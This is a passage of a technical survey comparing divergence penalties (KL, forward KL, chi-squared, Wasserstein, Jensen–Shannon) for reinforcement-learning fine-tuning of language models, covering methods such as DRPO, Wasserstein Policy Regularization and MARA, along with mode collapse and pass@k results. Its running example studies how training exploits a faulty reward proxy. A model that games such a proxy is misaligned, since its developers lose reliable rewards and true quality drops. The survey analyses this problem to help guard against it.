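DPPO discards a token's gradient completely once the token crosses the boundary, so nothing pulls it back. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) keeps the mask but improves the test for whether an update will increase the divergence, by taking into account how it changes the probabilities of all the other tokens. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, replace the mask with a gradual adjustment. Their method, DRPO, multiplies each token's gradient by

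1 − |change in probability|/δ if the update moves the token further from its old probability
1 + |change in probability|/δ if the update moves it back

The first weight reaches zero at a change of δ and reverses the update beyond that. The underlying penalty is the squared change in each token's probability, weighted by the size of the advantage. An earlier method, SPO, divides each squared change by the old probability, which makes the penalty a weighted chi-squared divergence. Yao and colleagues argue that this division makes rare tokens dominate the gradient, and they found that tokens with a probability of 1% or less make up 7.8% of sampled tokens.

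They compared the methods in six settings, using models with 1.5 to 35 billion parameters and math problems with checkable answers. Two of the settings used low-precision arithmetic. DRPO matched or exceeded the best accuracy of the other methods in all six. GRPO and SPO often collapsed at low precision, and training with no limit lost accuracy in three settings. Ordinary KL and total-variation penalties also did worse than DRPO. The total-variation penalty did worse because, as described above, its effect on a sampled token depends only on the direction of the change and not on its size.

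The reported settings don't fit Yao and colleagues' explanation for DRPO's success. They attribute most of the gain to correction outside DPPO's boundary, because applying the penalty only there worked about as well. But they set δ to 12.5, and a probability can't change by more than 1, so the weight always lies between 0.92 and 1.08, and no update reaches DRPO's boundary or reverses. A token outside DPPO's boundary therefore keeps at least 92% of the gradient that DPPO would have discarded. Training with no limit keeps all of that gradient and was less reliable, so either an adjustment of at most 8% matters a great deal or the code scales δ differently from the paper. In the setting that used low precision throughout, DPPO also matched DRPO when its threshold was raised to 0.6 from the 0.15 used in the main comparison.

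## Wasserstein distance, which counts how far probability moves

Total variation counts how much probability moves. A Wasserstein distance also counts how far it moves, as measured by the chosen ground metric.

A transport plan lists how much probability to move from each output to each other output in order to turn the reference policy into the trained one. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

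Wasserstein-1 = lowest total, over all transport plans, of probability moved × ground distance

(Wasserstein-2 uses squared ground distances and takes the square root of the total.)

In the running example, suppose that ordinary and good answers are 1 apart and that exploits are a distance d from both. Then

G: 0.0999 × 1 = 0.0999
E: 0.0099 × d

E is farther from the reference than G when d is above about 10. If d = 1, all three groups are equally far apart and Wasserstein-1 equals total variation.

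### Paraphrases and unseen outputs

*Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai et al., 2024) compares the sentences "Yes I will do it." and "Yes I'll do it." Suppose the reference uses the contraction once in 1,000 responses and the trained policy always uses it. The KL divergence is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. If the ground metric puts the two sentences 0.05 apart, the Wasserstein distance is 0.05. If the reference never used the contraction, the KL divergence would be infinite and the Wasserstein distance would still be 0.05.

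Like total variation, Wasserstein distance has the drawback of adding no extra penalty for outputs that are rare under the reference policy, so a small Wasserstein distance does not limit KL. A small KL does limit the Wasserstein distance if no two outputs are more than D apart. The Wasserstein distance is then at most D × total variation, which is at most D × √(KL/2) by Pinsker's inequality.

### The dual form and the bound on reward errors

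Take any score that changes by at most 1 per unit of ground distance. By the argument behind the earlier worst-case formula, its average can't change by more than the cost of the cheapest transport plan. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem adds that some score of this kind reaches that cost exactly:

Wasserstein-1 = largest value, over all such scores, of (average under the trained policy − average under the reference)

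A reward error whose steepest rate of change is L is L times such a score, which gives the earlier bound:

rise in average error ≤ L × Wasserstein-1

In the running example, L is 20/d because the error rises from 0 to 20 over a distance d. For E, the bound is 0.198, which equals the actual rise in average error. A limit just wide enough to allow G lets the average error rise by up to 2.0/d, so G's gain in proxy reward guarantees a real improvement only if d is above 20.

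Measuring the reference's average error doesn't tighten this bound. Kulynych and Asoodeh (2026), in *Integral Probability Boundaries*, study bounds based on the largest gap between a score's averages under two distributions, taken over a class of scores. For scores between 0 and 1, this gap is total variation, and they get sharper bounds by using the reference's average, especially for rare harms. They prove that using this average doesn't improve the bound for scores with a limited rate of change, because adding a constant to such a score produces another score in the class.

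### The ground metric decides what training does

With a small limit on Wasserstein distance, the policy that maximizes proxy reward makes whichever change gains the most reward per unit of distance. Turning an ordinary answer into a good one gains 1 per unit, and turning it into an exploit gains 10/d. The table shows the policy that maximizes proxy reward under a limit of 0.1.

| Distance d to exploits | Share of good answers | Share of exploits | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
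|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 10% | 0.01% | 0.101 | 0.099 |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 1.101 | −0.901 |
| 5 | 10% | 2.0% | 0.301 | −0.101 |
| 9 | 10% | 1.1% | 0.212 | −0.012 |
| Above 10 | 20% | 0.01% | 0.201 | 0.199 |

The outcome switches from harmful to good at d = 10, although neither the reward model nor the reference has changed. This threshold depends on how highly the proxy scores exploits, and hardly at all on how rare they are under the reference. If the proxy gave them 10,000 points, d would have to exceed 10,000 for the outcome to be good.

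Wasserstein distance works very well when the metric is right. With d = 20, the true reward rises steadily to 0.999 at a limit of 0.9, slightly higher than under any ratio cap, and drops below the reference's only when the limit exceeds about 2.5. A penalty with any β between about 0.48 and 1 also works, turning every ordinary answer into a good one. With d = 5, no limit or penalty improves on the reference.

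### One "not", and nonsense in the right place

A reasonable-looking metric can place responses with opposite meanings closer together than paraphrases. One simple metric counts the word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one response into another. "These pills are not safe with alcohol" is then 1 away from "These pills are safe with alcohol", while a faithful paraphrase might be 6 away. A Wasserstein limit of 0.1 would let the policy drop the "not" in a tenth of its responses.

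Sentence embeddings are the usual alternative. An embedding model is a network that turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. But two sentences that differ by one "not" may also get similar lists, because they share a topic and nearly all their words. The network also gives gibberish a list of numbers, and training on ordinary text doesn't force that list to be far from those of sensible writing. The string of cheerful words that fooled the sentiment classifier of Ziegler and colleagues could well land near real positive reviews.

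The scale of the metric also matters. Many methods use cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings and can't exceed 2. For exploits to be ten times as far from ordinary answers as good answers are, good and ordinary answers would have to be less than 0.2 apart. For an exploit with a score of 10,000, good and ordinary answers would have to be almost identical.

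An embedding metric is in effect a second proxy, alongside the reward model. Training under a Wasserstein penalty favors responses with a high score and a low measured distance, so it can exploit mistakes in either network.

### When reward errors change slowly

The bound is useful if small changes to a response cause only small changes in the reward error, as can happen with length bias. Suppose the ground metric is the difference in word count, and the proxy's only mistake is to add 0.01 too much reward for each extra word. If the Wasserstein distance is limited to 20 words, the average error can rise by at most 0.2, however rare the longer answers were under the reference. A gradual bias toward politeness or bullet points would behave similarly under a metric that tracked those features.

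Adversarial inputs are designed to violate this assumption, because they use small changes to produce a large change in a network's output. L is the highest rate at which error changes with distance between any two responses, so a single bad pair can make the bound too loose to be useful. If two responses are 0.01 apart and have errors of 0 and 20, L is at least 2,000, and even a Wasserstein limit of 0.001 allows the average error to rise by 2. Ordinary text may contain few such pairs, but training searches for high scores, so it is more likely than random sampling to find them.

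Measuring distance inside the reward model doesn't solve this. The score is usually a linear function of the network's final internal representation, so the proxy reward can't change quickly in that space. But the true reward still can, because the network may represent a good answer and a harmful one almost identically. The metric would then place the two answers close together when it should separate them.

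### Wasserstein Policy Regularization

*Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL penalty in PPO with a Wasserstein distance between next-token distributions. In the paper's motivating example, each policy must say what a picture of a small cat shows. The reference favors "cat", one trained policy favors "kitten" and another favors "table". Of the distances the paper compares, only the Wasserstein distance puts the "kitten" policy closer to the reference than the "table" policy.

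The ground metric is the Euclidean distance between two tokens' embeddings, which are the lists of numbers the reference model uses to represent tokens. These embeddings stay fixed during training, so the distances only need to be computed once.

Finding the cheapest transport plan at every token would be too slow, because the number of possible moves is the square of the vocabulary size. Na and colleagues therefore smooth the problem by subtracting 1/λ times the plan's entropy from its cost, which favors plans that spread probability over many moves. The best smoothed plan has a simple form:

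probability moved between tokens i and j = u(i) × e^(−λ × cost(i, j)) × v(j)

The Sinkhorn algorithm finds u and v by rescaling u so that the plan matches the trained policy's probabilities, then rescaling v so that it matches the reference's, and repeating until the values settle. Smoothing introduces a slight bias because the policy with the lowest penalty is a blurred version of the reference that gives some probability to neighboring tokens. The experiments use λ = 100, which keeps the blur small unless tokens are very close together.

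The dual form turns the distance into a price for each token. Without smoothing, it assigns a number φ to each token under the trained policy and ψ to each token under the reference, with φ(i) + ψ(j) never above the cost of moving between i and j. The largest possible value of

average φ under the trained policy + average ψ under the reference

is the Wasserstein distance. Suppose the reference always says "cat", "kitten" is 0.2 away and "table" is 1 away. Suitable prices are 0 for "cat", 0.2 for "kitten" and 1 for "table", so each token costs as much as its distance from the word it replaces. In the smoothed version, φ(i) is log u(i)/λ. (The paper prints this with a minus sign, which contradicts its own derivation and would turn the penalty into a bonus.) Training subtracts β × φ from the reward for each sampled token, just as it would subtract β times the log ratio under KL.

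Na and colleagues prove that this is equivalent, up to a constant, to penalizing the smoothed distance. It gives the right gradient for the choice of a single token. But that constant is fixed only for a given preceding text, which the policy also influences, so over a whole response the per-token penalties only approximate the intended penalty.

Two shortcuts limit the computation and memory required. The method stores distances only from each token to its 512 nearest neighbors and treats all others as infinite. At each step, it also keeps only the sampled token and the 128 most probable tokens under each policy, and combines the rest into a single dummy token, so the calculation involves at most 258 entries. Training took 2.5% longer than with KL, and peak memory on one processor rose from 64 to 79 gigabytes.

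#### Results against other penalties

Na and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, to summarize Reddit posts and to hold helpful conversations. They tried up to eight values of β for each penalty and reported the best model. GPT-4o then compared responses to five random samples of 50 prompts.

| Penalty | Summaries: wins against reference | Summaries: wins against KL | Dialogue: wins against reference | Dialogue: wins against KL |
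|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 84.8% | – | 82.8% | – |
| Forward KL | 31.6% | 4.0% | 80.8% | 56.4% |
| Total variation | 36.4% | 5.2% | 74.8% | 37.6% |
| Chi-squared | 90.4% | 54.0% | 79.6% | 34.4% |
| Wasserstein | 92.4% | 60.8% | 85.2% | 61.6% |

The advantage over KL was about three times the reported uncertainty on both tasks. The advantage was smaller with other models, at 56.0% for a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model on dialogue and 53.2% for Gemma-7B on summaries. On 5,000 programming problems, CodeGemma-7B solved 8.8% on the first attempt with the Wasserstein penalty and 8.3% with KL. On MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, the Wasserstein model scored 4.27 and the KL model 4.00, but forward KL reached 4.25.

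The very poor summaries under forward KL and total variation are weak evidence about the distances themselves. A strong enough penalty of any kind keeps a policy close to the reference, so the policy should win about half of its comparisons against the reference. Na and colleagues attribute the failures to exploding probability ratios and unstable training. The Wasserstein method worked over a wider range of β, so stability may also explain much of its success.

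Evidence that meaning accounts for the gains is weaker. During training on summaries, the Wasserstein and KL penalties had a correlation of 0.92, so they mostly penalized the same things. Na and colleagues also compared the penalties with BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. On dialogue, the Wasserstein penalty's correlation with BERTScore was 0.17 and KL's was 0.02, but on summaries the two were close (0.22 and 0.17). Using the embeddings of the larger Gemma model to train the smaller one lowered the win rate against KL from 60.8% to 55.6%.

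These experiments show that the penalty can produce responses that GPT-4o prefers, but they don't test whether the penalty protects against reward errors better than KL does. None of them tracked a proxy and a gold reward as optimization increased.

#### What a token metric misses

The distance between two tokens is the same in every sentence. Replacing "increase" with "decrease" may count as a small change because the two words appear in similar contexts and so may have similar embeddings, but in a dosage instruction it could be fatal. Inserting "not" is measured by the distance from "not" to the token the reference would have put there, regardless of how it changes the sentence's meaning.

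The method also compares the two policies after the same preceding text. Once the trained policy has produced one unusual word, the reference may continue in the same direction, so the rest of the response adds almost no distance. A harmful response can therefore have a small total distance if it depends on a few small substitutions. The metric also has to cover the policy's entire vocabulary, so embeddings from a model that splits text into different tokens can't be used directly.

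### Comparing whole responses

The idea of measuring distance between larger units of behavior is older than language-model training with human feedback. *Learning to Score Behaviors for Guided Policy Optimization* (2019) maps each of an agent's full trajectories to a point in a "behavior" space and uses the Wasserstein dual to learn a function that scores those points. Training adds these scores to the reward, much as Na and colleagues subtract their token scores.

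Jinnai and colleagues apply a metric on whole responses to best-of-n sampling. Their method draws n responses from the reference and returns the one with the highest value of

proxy reward + β × average similarity to all the sampled responses

where similarity is the cosine between sentence embeddings. The second term is a Wasserstein distance in disguise. If a policy always gives the response y, there is only one possible transport plan, which moves all the reference's probability to y. The cost is the average distance from the reference's responses to y, so maximizing average similarity minimizes the distance.

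In the running example, take a batch with the same proportions as the reference. The average distance from the batch is about 0.9 for a good answer, 0.1 for an ordinary one and d for an exploit. The good answer wins if β is between 9/(d − 0.9) and 1.25. As before, this is possible only if the exploit is far enough away, which here means d must exceed about 8.1.

KL is an awkward alternative here because the KL divergence of a policy that always returns response y is minus the logarithm of y's probability, which depends heavily on the length of y. For one question about Broadway actors, Jinnai and colleagues found values from 627 to 5,870 across 128 responses. Using this divergence as a penalty usually gave no improvement over plain best-of-n.

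They tested the Wasserstein version with two language models, three sets of prompts and three proxies whose rankings agreed only weakly with those of a gold reward model (correlations of 0.32 to 0.40). No people judged the responses. With up to 128 responses per prompt, the Wasserstein version usually achieved higher gold scores and lower proxy scores than plain best-of-n, as expected of a method that guards against overoptimization. The best β ranged from 0.05 to 20 and had to be chosen using gold scores, though about 10 prompts were enough to choose it.

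Two things complicate this result. Choosing the response most similar to the others already works well for generating text without a reward model, so the term may add information about quality as well as caution. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, also found that a simple adjustment for response length matched or beat the earlier methods. They connect regularized best-of-n to the adversarial reading of penalties, but the guarantee covers versions that choose responses at random from an optimized distribution and doesn't directly apply to the version that always returns the top response.

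*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) compares models by the average cosine distance between the embeddings of their responses, using 10 responses per prompt from each model. Wasserstein distance uses the transport plan with the smallest average distance, but this measure averages over every pairing of one model's responses with the other's, so even two identical models are some distance apart unless they always give the same answer to a given prompt.

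*ENIGMA* (Seneque, Ho and colleagues, 2025) penalizes a Sinkhorn divergence between the internal representations of the trained and reference models. This divergence corrects the blur described above. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way gained 6.9 percentage points on difficult science questions and 12.1 on a test of truthfulness. The training also rewarded responses for reflecting written principles, so these gains can't be credited to the distance.

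Images and robot movements offer more natural metrics than text. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) supplements an existing KL-type penalty with penalties on the difference between the generated images and the original model's images. One of these, the Fréchet distance, is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between normal distributions fitted to image features. At the same reward, the paper's methods reduced drift from the original model by up to 12%. *JKO-GRPO* (2026) uses Wasserstein steps to train robot policies, where the distance between two actions can be a physical quantity.

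### Wasserstein balls around the preference data

Several methods use Wasserstein distance to address uncertainty about the data rather than to limit how far training can move the policy from the reference. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) defines a Wasserstein or KL ball around the distribution of prompts, response pairs and labels used for DPO, then trains the policy to do well on the worst data distribution inside it. This is the usual role of distributionally robust optimization, and it prepares the policy for users whose preferences differ from the annotators'.

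*TPO* (2026) divides the data into groups and allows for errors in each group's share, prompts and preferences. There is no natural distance between groups, so it sets the distance between any two to 1, which makes the Wasserstein distance between group shares equal to their total variation distance. Within each group, it uses separate Wasserstein balls for prompts and preferences.

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) instead puts a chi-squared limit on the label of each comparison. If annotators prefer one response with probability q, the worst case may use any probability p for which

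(p − q)² / (q × (1 − q)) ≤ ρ

With q = 0.9 and ρ = 0.1, the preference can weaken to about 0.81.

These methods build on DPO and keep its KL penalty toward the reference policy. Developers could combine robust treatment of the data with any distance from the reference, since the data treatment concerns which preferences to trust and the distance concerns how far the policy should move in response to them.

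## The direction of KL, loss of diversity and forgetting

KL, chi-squared and ratio caps mainly limit what a policy adds to the reference's behavior. Forward KL mainly limits what it drops, because it averages over the reference's outputs instead of the trained policy's:

forward KL = sum over outputs of reference probability × log(reference probability / trained probability)

For the two policies in the running example, with the terms in the order ordinary answers, good answers, exploits:

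G: 0.9 × log 1.125 + 0.0999 × log 0.5 + 0.0001 × log 1 = 0.106 − 0.069 + 0 = 0.037 nats
E: 0.9 × log 1.010 + 0.0999 × log 1.010 + 0.0001 × log 0.01 = 0.0090 + 0.0010 − 0.0005 = 0.0095 nats

E's forward KL from the reference is only about a quarter of G's, so any forward KL limit that permits G also permits E. But a policy that never gives a good answer and otherwise copies the reference has an infinite forward KL, even though its ordinary KL is only 0.105 nats.

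Researchers also often choose forward KL because they believe it preserves variety in a policy's answers, whereas ordinary KL, also called reverse KL, makes the policy settle on one kind of answer.

### Fitting one peak to two

The belief comes from a problem in statistics. Suppose the target distribution is an equal mixture of two normal distributions, centered at −4 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 1, and we fit a single normal distribution to it. Reverse KL is KL(fit || target) and forward KL is KL(target || fit).

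| Fitted distribution | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Center 4, standard deviation 1 | 0.69 | 15.3 |
| Center 0, standard deviation 4.1 | 2.1 | 0.72 |

The narrow fit is almost exactly the best one under reverse KL, and the broad fit is the best one under forward KL. Reverse KL averages over the fit, so ignoring one peak adds only log 2 to the divergence, while putting probability where the target has almost none increases it a lot. This behavior is called mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak. Forward KL averages over the target, so missing a peak increases the divergence greatly, and the fit stretches to cover both. The drawback of this mode-covering behavior is that the broad fit puts 37% of its probability between −2 and 2, where the target has only 2%.

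*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) points out that the two directions of KL give different results in this example because a distribution with one peak can't match a target with two. If the fitted distribution is flexible enough to match the target, both divergences are zero when it does, so minimizing either one gives the same result. Language models are very flexible, so the example is a poor guide to their behavior unless something prevents them from matching the target.

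### The penalty and the target

KL has two roles in RLHF that are easy to confuse. As a penalty, it measures how far the trained policy is from the reference. By the earlier identity, maximizing the penalized reward also minimizes KL(trained || tilted), so training moves the policy toward the tilted policy. Mode-seeking in the statistical sense describes how the trained policy approaches this target. Whether the target itself contains varied answers depends on the reference, the rewards and β.

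For any two outputs A and B, the tilted policy satisfies

odds of A over B = reference odds × e^((reward of A − reward of B)/β)

Suppose the reference gives one correct answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. If both have the same reward, the exponential is 1 and the odds stay at 9 to 1 for every β. If the rarer answer's reward is 0.1 higher and β is 0.01, its odds rise by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, and the optimal policy gives it almost every time. At β = 0.001, the factor is about 10^43.

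GX-Chen and colleagues argue from this formula that reward gaps and penalty strength drive the loss of diversity, and that the direction of KL matters much less. The formula also implies that two answers become equally likely when β equals the difference in their rewards divided by the difference in their log reference probabilities. In a small simulation with two high-scoring peaks, the formula predicted that the preferred peak would switch at β = 0.132, and the switch occurred between 0.15 and 0.10.

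They count an optimum as diverse only if every high-reward output has a high probability. A 9 to 1 split between equally good answers fails this standard, even though training has not made the split more uneven. Some of the disagreement about whether KL causes collapse is about this definition of diversity.

In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) blame reverse KL for mode collapse, but they mean reverse KL to a reward-based target, not the penalty toward the reference. Minimizing forward KL to that target would require samples from it, which are hard to get. Their method, DMPO, instead compares the policy's relative preferences within each group of sampled responses with shares proportional to e^(reward/α), where α is a temperature, and penalizes the squared differences. On hard combinatorial problems, its solutions averaged 43.9% on a quality score, against 40.1% for GRPO.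 This suggests that DMPO explores better, but it is only indirect evidence about the direction of KL, because the loss is a squared error and is unaffected by solutions the policy never samples.

GX-Chen and colleagues prove that using a forward KL penalty (maximizing reward minus β × forward KL) is not equivalent to minimizing forward KL toward any fixed target.

Some experiments may also have used forward KL by accident. GX-Chen and colleagues mention GRPO as a possible case. Its usual penalty for a sampled token is

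ratio − log ratio − 1, where ratio = reference probability / trained probability

The k3 estimator of KL is r − 1 − log r, where r is the reference policy's probability of a sample divided by the trained policy's. Its average over samples from the trained policy is the reverse KL. But if training code differentiates the estimator while treating the samples as fixed, the average gradient is that of the forward KL. Results labeled "reverse KL" are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the code computes the gradient.

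### What a forward KL penalty protects

To find the optimum, set the marginal value of probability, reward + β × reference/trained, equal to a constant Λ for all outputs. This gives

trained probability = β × reference probability / (Λ − reward)

where Λ is greater than the highest reward and makes the probabilities sum to one. Equally good answers again keep their reference proportions. The difference is in how fast a worse answer declines, which is in inverse proportion to Λ − reward instead of exponentially.

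It follows that Λ is at most β above the highest reward, so every output keeps at least

β / (β + shortfall)

of its reference probability, where the shortfall is how far its reward falls below the highest one. With β = 0.1, an answer that scores 1 point below the best keeps at least one eleventh of its original probability. Forward KL therefore protects the reference's habits, including bad ones. With the corrected proxy from earlier, which scores exploits at −10, and β = 1, the optimal policy under ordinary KL produces an exploit about once in 260 million responses, but under forward KL it still does so once in 113,000.

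Forward KL does not similarly protect against new behavior. The earlier policy that puts 1% of its probability on a response with reference probability 10^(−150) has a KL of 3.4 nats but a forward KL of only 0.01 nats. In the earlier worst-case formula, φ*(t) for forward KL is −log(1 − t), which is infinite once t reaches 1. Forward KL therefore controls only bounded errors, as total variation does.

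With the original faulty proxy, the highest true reward under a forward KL penalty is 0.103, near β = 14, compared with 0.113 under ordinary KL and 0.89 under chi-squared. Below about β = 11, training leaves the model worse than the reference, and at β = 5 the model produces exploits 49% of the time. Making exploits rarer in the reference wouldn't help at that β. Even if the reference produced them only once in a trillion responses, they would still make up about 49% of responses after training.

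### From forward KL to chi-squared

The two directions of KL are limits of one family, the alpha-divergences:

alpha-divergence = (1 − average of w^(1−α) under the reference) / (α(1 − α))

where w is the density ratio. As α approaches 0, this becomes ordinary KL, and as α approaches 1, it becomes forward KL. (Some papers number the family the other way round.) For α between 0 and 1, the optimal density ratio is

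(β / (α(Λ − reward)))^(1/α)

At α = ½, a poor answer's probability falls as the inverse square of Λ − reward, between forward KL's inverse proportion and ordinary KL's exponential decay. The family also continues past ordinary KL. At α = −1, it gives half the chi-squared divergence, and the formula becomes the linear rule from the chi-squared section wherever the probability is above zero. Moving toward forward KL better protects what the reference already does, while moving toward chi-squared better protects against rare outputs becoming common.

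The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, another compromise, averages the KL divergences of the two policies from their equal mixture. It is the same in both directions and never exceeds log 2, so the penalty for dropping an answer completely is finite.

The table compares these penalties for a reference policy that gives one answer 90% probability and another 10%, where the rarer answer scores 0.1 higher. It shows how much probability the common answer keeps under each penalty. JS is a quarter of KL for small changes, so it has four times the weight in the table.

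| β | KL | JS, weight 4β | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 77% | 72% | 68% |
| 0.01 | 0.04% | 0.6% | 8.9% |
| 0.001 | about 0 | about 0 | 0.9% |

So the direction of KL does matter at a given small β. But with only two answers, any split that one penalty produces can be reached with the others by changing β. Ordinary KL would also leave the common answer at 8.9% if β were 0.022. Forward KL's only advantage in this case is that it is less sensitive to the choice of β. With three or more answers, the penalties can lead to different policies.

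Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that none of these three penalties prevents concentration in general. If the best strategy's reward exceeds the next best strategy's by a large enough multiple of β, the optimal policy gives the best strategy nearly all the probability. Suppose there are two strategies and the reference policy uses the better one 10% of the time. For the optimal policy to use it 99% of the time, the reward gap must be about 6.8β under ordinary KL and 90β under forward KL. For JS, their proof guarantees this only once the gap reaches 69β, but solving the two-strategy case exactly gives 2.2β. At the same β, JS therefore allows concentration at a smaller reward gap than ordinary KL does.

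### Why repeated attempts can fail more often

Much of the evidence on diversity comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer and gives 1 point if it is correct and 0 if not. Researchers usually report pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Training can raise pass@1 but lower pass@k at larger k. Suppose a model solves each of two problems half the time. Its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@8 is 99.6%. If training makes it solve one problem every time and the other 10% of the time, pass@1 rises to 55% but pass@8 falls to 78%.

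With a reward of 0 or 1, the tilted policy, which is the exact optimum, makes correct answers more probable on every training problem that the reference sometimes solves and sometimes fails, so pass@k rises for every k. The same is true of the exact optimum under a forward KL penalty. A fall in pass@k on the training problems must therefore come from how training approaches the optimum, from limits on what the model can represent, or from effects that carry over from one problem to another.

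In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) shows that as β shrinks, the tilted policy approaches what he calls the filtered model, which is the reference with its wrong answers removed and the relative proportions of the right ones unchanged. Without a penalty, every policy that is always right earns the same reward, whether it gives one answer or many. Any KL penalty, however small, breaks this tie in favor of the filtered model, because that is the always-correct policy closest to the reference.

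But a real model may be unable to match the filtered model exactly. The comparison between two imperfect policies then depends on

difference in accuracy − β × difference in KL from the reference

and as β shrinks, accuracy outweighs everything else. In Dymetman's example there are five possible outputs, three of them correct. One policy is right 93% of the time and has a total variation of only 0.07 from the filtered model. Another is right 98% of the time, but gives a single answer 88% of the time and has a total variation of 0.54. Below a β of about 0.064, the penalized reward is higher for the narrow policy.

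This also explains how equal rewards for correct answers can turn into reward gaps between strategies. Suppose the reference uses two methods equally often, and one works 90% of the time and the other 80%. A policy that could reproduce the successful attempts and none of the failures would use the methods in a ratio of 9 to 8. But if the policy can choose a method without being able to tell in advance whether it will work, the methods' expected rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.01, the optimal policy then favors the better method by 22,000 to 1. GX-Chen's formula and Dymetman's account of restricted models are therefore consistent. Huang, Xu and Li's theorem on penalties also assumes each strategy has a fixed reward, so it applies only when strategies differ in reliability.

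Training dynamics can narrow a policy even when the rewards are equal. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that maximizing expected reward itself causes this, and that too little exploration or too weak a penalty doesn't fully explain it. For example, suppose a policy gives one correct answer with probability 0.45, another with probability 0.05 and a wrong answer with probability 0.5. Ordinary gradient steps on the logits, the numbers that a softmax converts into probabilities, raise each correct answer's logit in proportion to its current probability, so the more common correct answer gains faster. With no penalty, the odds between the two correct answers grow from 9:1 to about 80:1 by the time the policy is right 99% of the time.

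In one of GX-Chen's experiments, Qwen2.5-3B had to output either 1 or 2, and both earned full reward. Across several values of β and random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty settled on a single number, usually 1, which the original model already preferred. The exact optimum would have kept the original proportions. Unless the original model almost never output 2, the training dynamics must have contributed to this collapse.

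Their remedy, called MARA, changes the rewards. Among responses that score above a threshold, it picks the one most probable under the reference, then gives every other response above the threshold that response's reward plus

β × (log reference probability of the chosen response − log reference probability of this one)

The bonus exactly cancels the differences in probability that the reference policy gives the high-scoring responses, so the optimal policy makes them all equally likely. In the number task, many runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often. On creative questions, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 1.45 on a separate reward model with a reverse KL penalty and 1.60 with a forward one, compared with 1.32 for GRPO.

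The same bonus would be dangerous with a faulty proxy. If we treat each group in the running example as a single output and set the threshold at 1, exploits become exactly as likely as good answers at every β. Only the reference's low probability of producing exploits counted against them, and the method removes that disadvantage. The method suits tasks where a checker can be trusted.

### Experiments with different penalties

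Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) make the strongest experimental case for forward KL and JS in *The Choice of Divergence*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries, then tested it on the same kind of task (Bird), on queries from other domains (Spider) and on mathematics. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The mathematics column averages six tests with 8 to 64 attempts per problem.

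| Penalty | Bird, one attempt | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| None (GRPO) | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Alpha-divergence, α = 0.2 | 60.1 | 69.1 | 80.1 | 57.9 |
| Alpha-divergence, α = 0.5 | 60.8 | 69.8 | 82.5 | 56.6 |
| Alpha-divergence, α = 0.8 | 60.5 | 70.4 | 83.6 | 58.8 |
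| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| JS | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

On Bird, forward KL was no better than ordinary KL at 16 attempts. Its advantage appeared on the tasks furthest from the training data and exceeded 12 points on mathematics. Over seven tests with repeated attempts, models trained on mathematics instead averaged 54.4% with forward KL, 54.2% with JS and 49.6% with ordinary KL. With the stronger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the averages were 70.4%, 70.7% and 68.0%.

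These comparisons changed more than the direction of KL. The new method applies its penalty only to problems that the original model already solved in at least 6 of 8 attempts (7 of 8 for Qwen), and it computes the penalty on saved correct responses. With forward KL, this amounts to further training on solutions the model could already produce, which may explain the gains. The alpha-divergence results also suggest that direction alone doesn't explain the differences. If it did, α = 0.2 should behave much like ordinary KL, but it solved 9 percentage points more of the mathematics problems.

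Li, Zhou and colleagues also applied the JS version to all the training problems. This stronger pull toward old solutions preserved more of them but reduced learning. The Bird result at 16 attempts rose to 76.6%, above the original model, while the single-attempt result fell to 57.4%, below GRPO.

Later results are less favorable to JS. Huang, Xu and Li trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B with GRPO plus either a KL or a JS penalty. Ordinary KL had the higher average accuracy in four of the six comparisons on mathematics. On the 500-problem test, it led by 0.4 points with both models. The other two tests are based on a competition with 30 problems a year, where a gap of 3.3 points can be a single problem. The scores are averages over four attempts and don't measure diversity, so they don't refute the pass@k results, but they show that JS is not reliably better for accuracy.

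They also observed a more serious failure, in which accuracy rose for a while and then dropped abruptly. This happened under GRPO with either penalty and under three methods with no penalty. They attribute the drop to training that concentrates on a single strategy until the model can no longer solve varied problems. Their method, Mesh Learning, gives the model hints toward four different strategies for each problem and adds a penalty when some strategies gain probability faster than others. This penalty is a KL divergence from an equal split across strategies to each strategy's growth relative to the original model. Mesh Learning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the 2026 competition from 43.3% to 56.7%. The hints alone brought little or no improvement.

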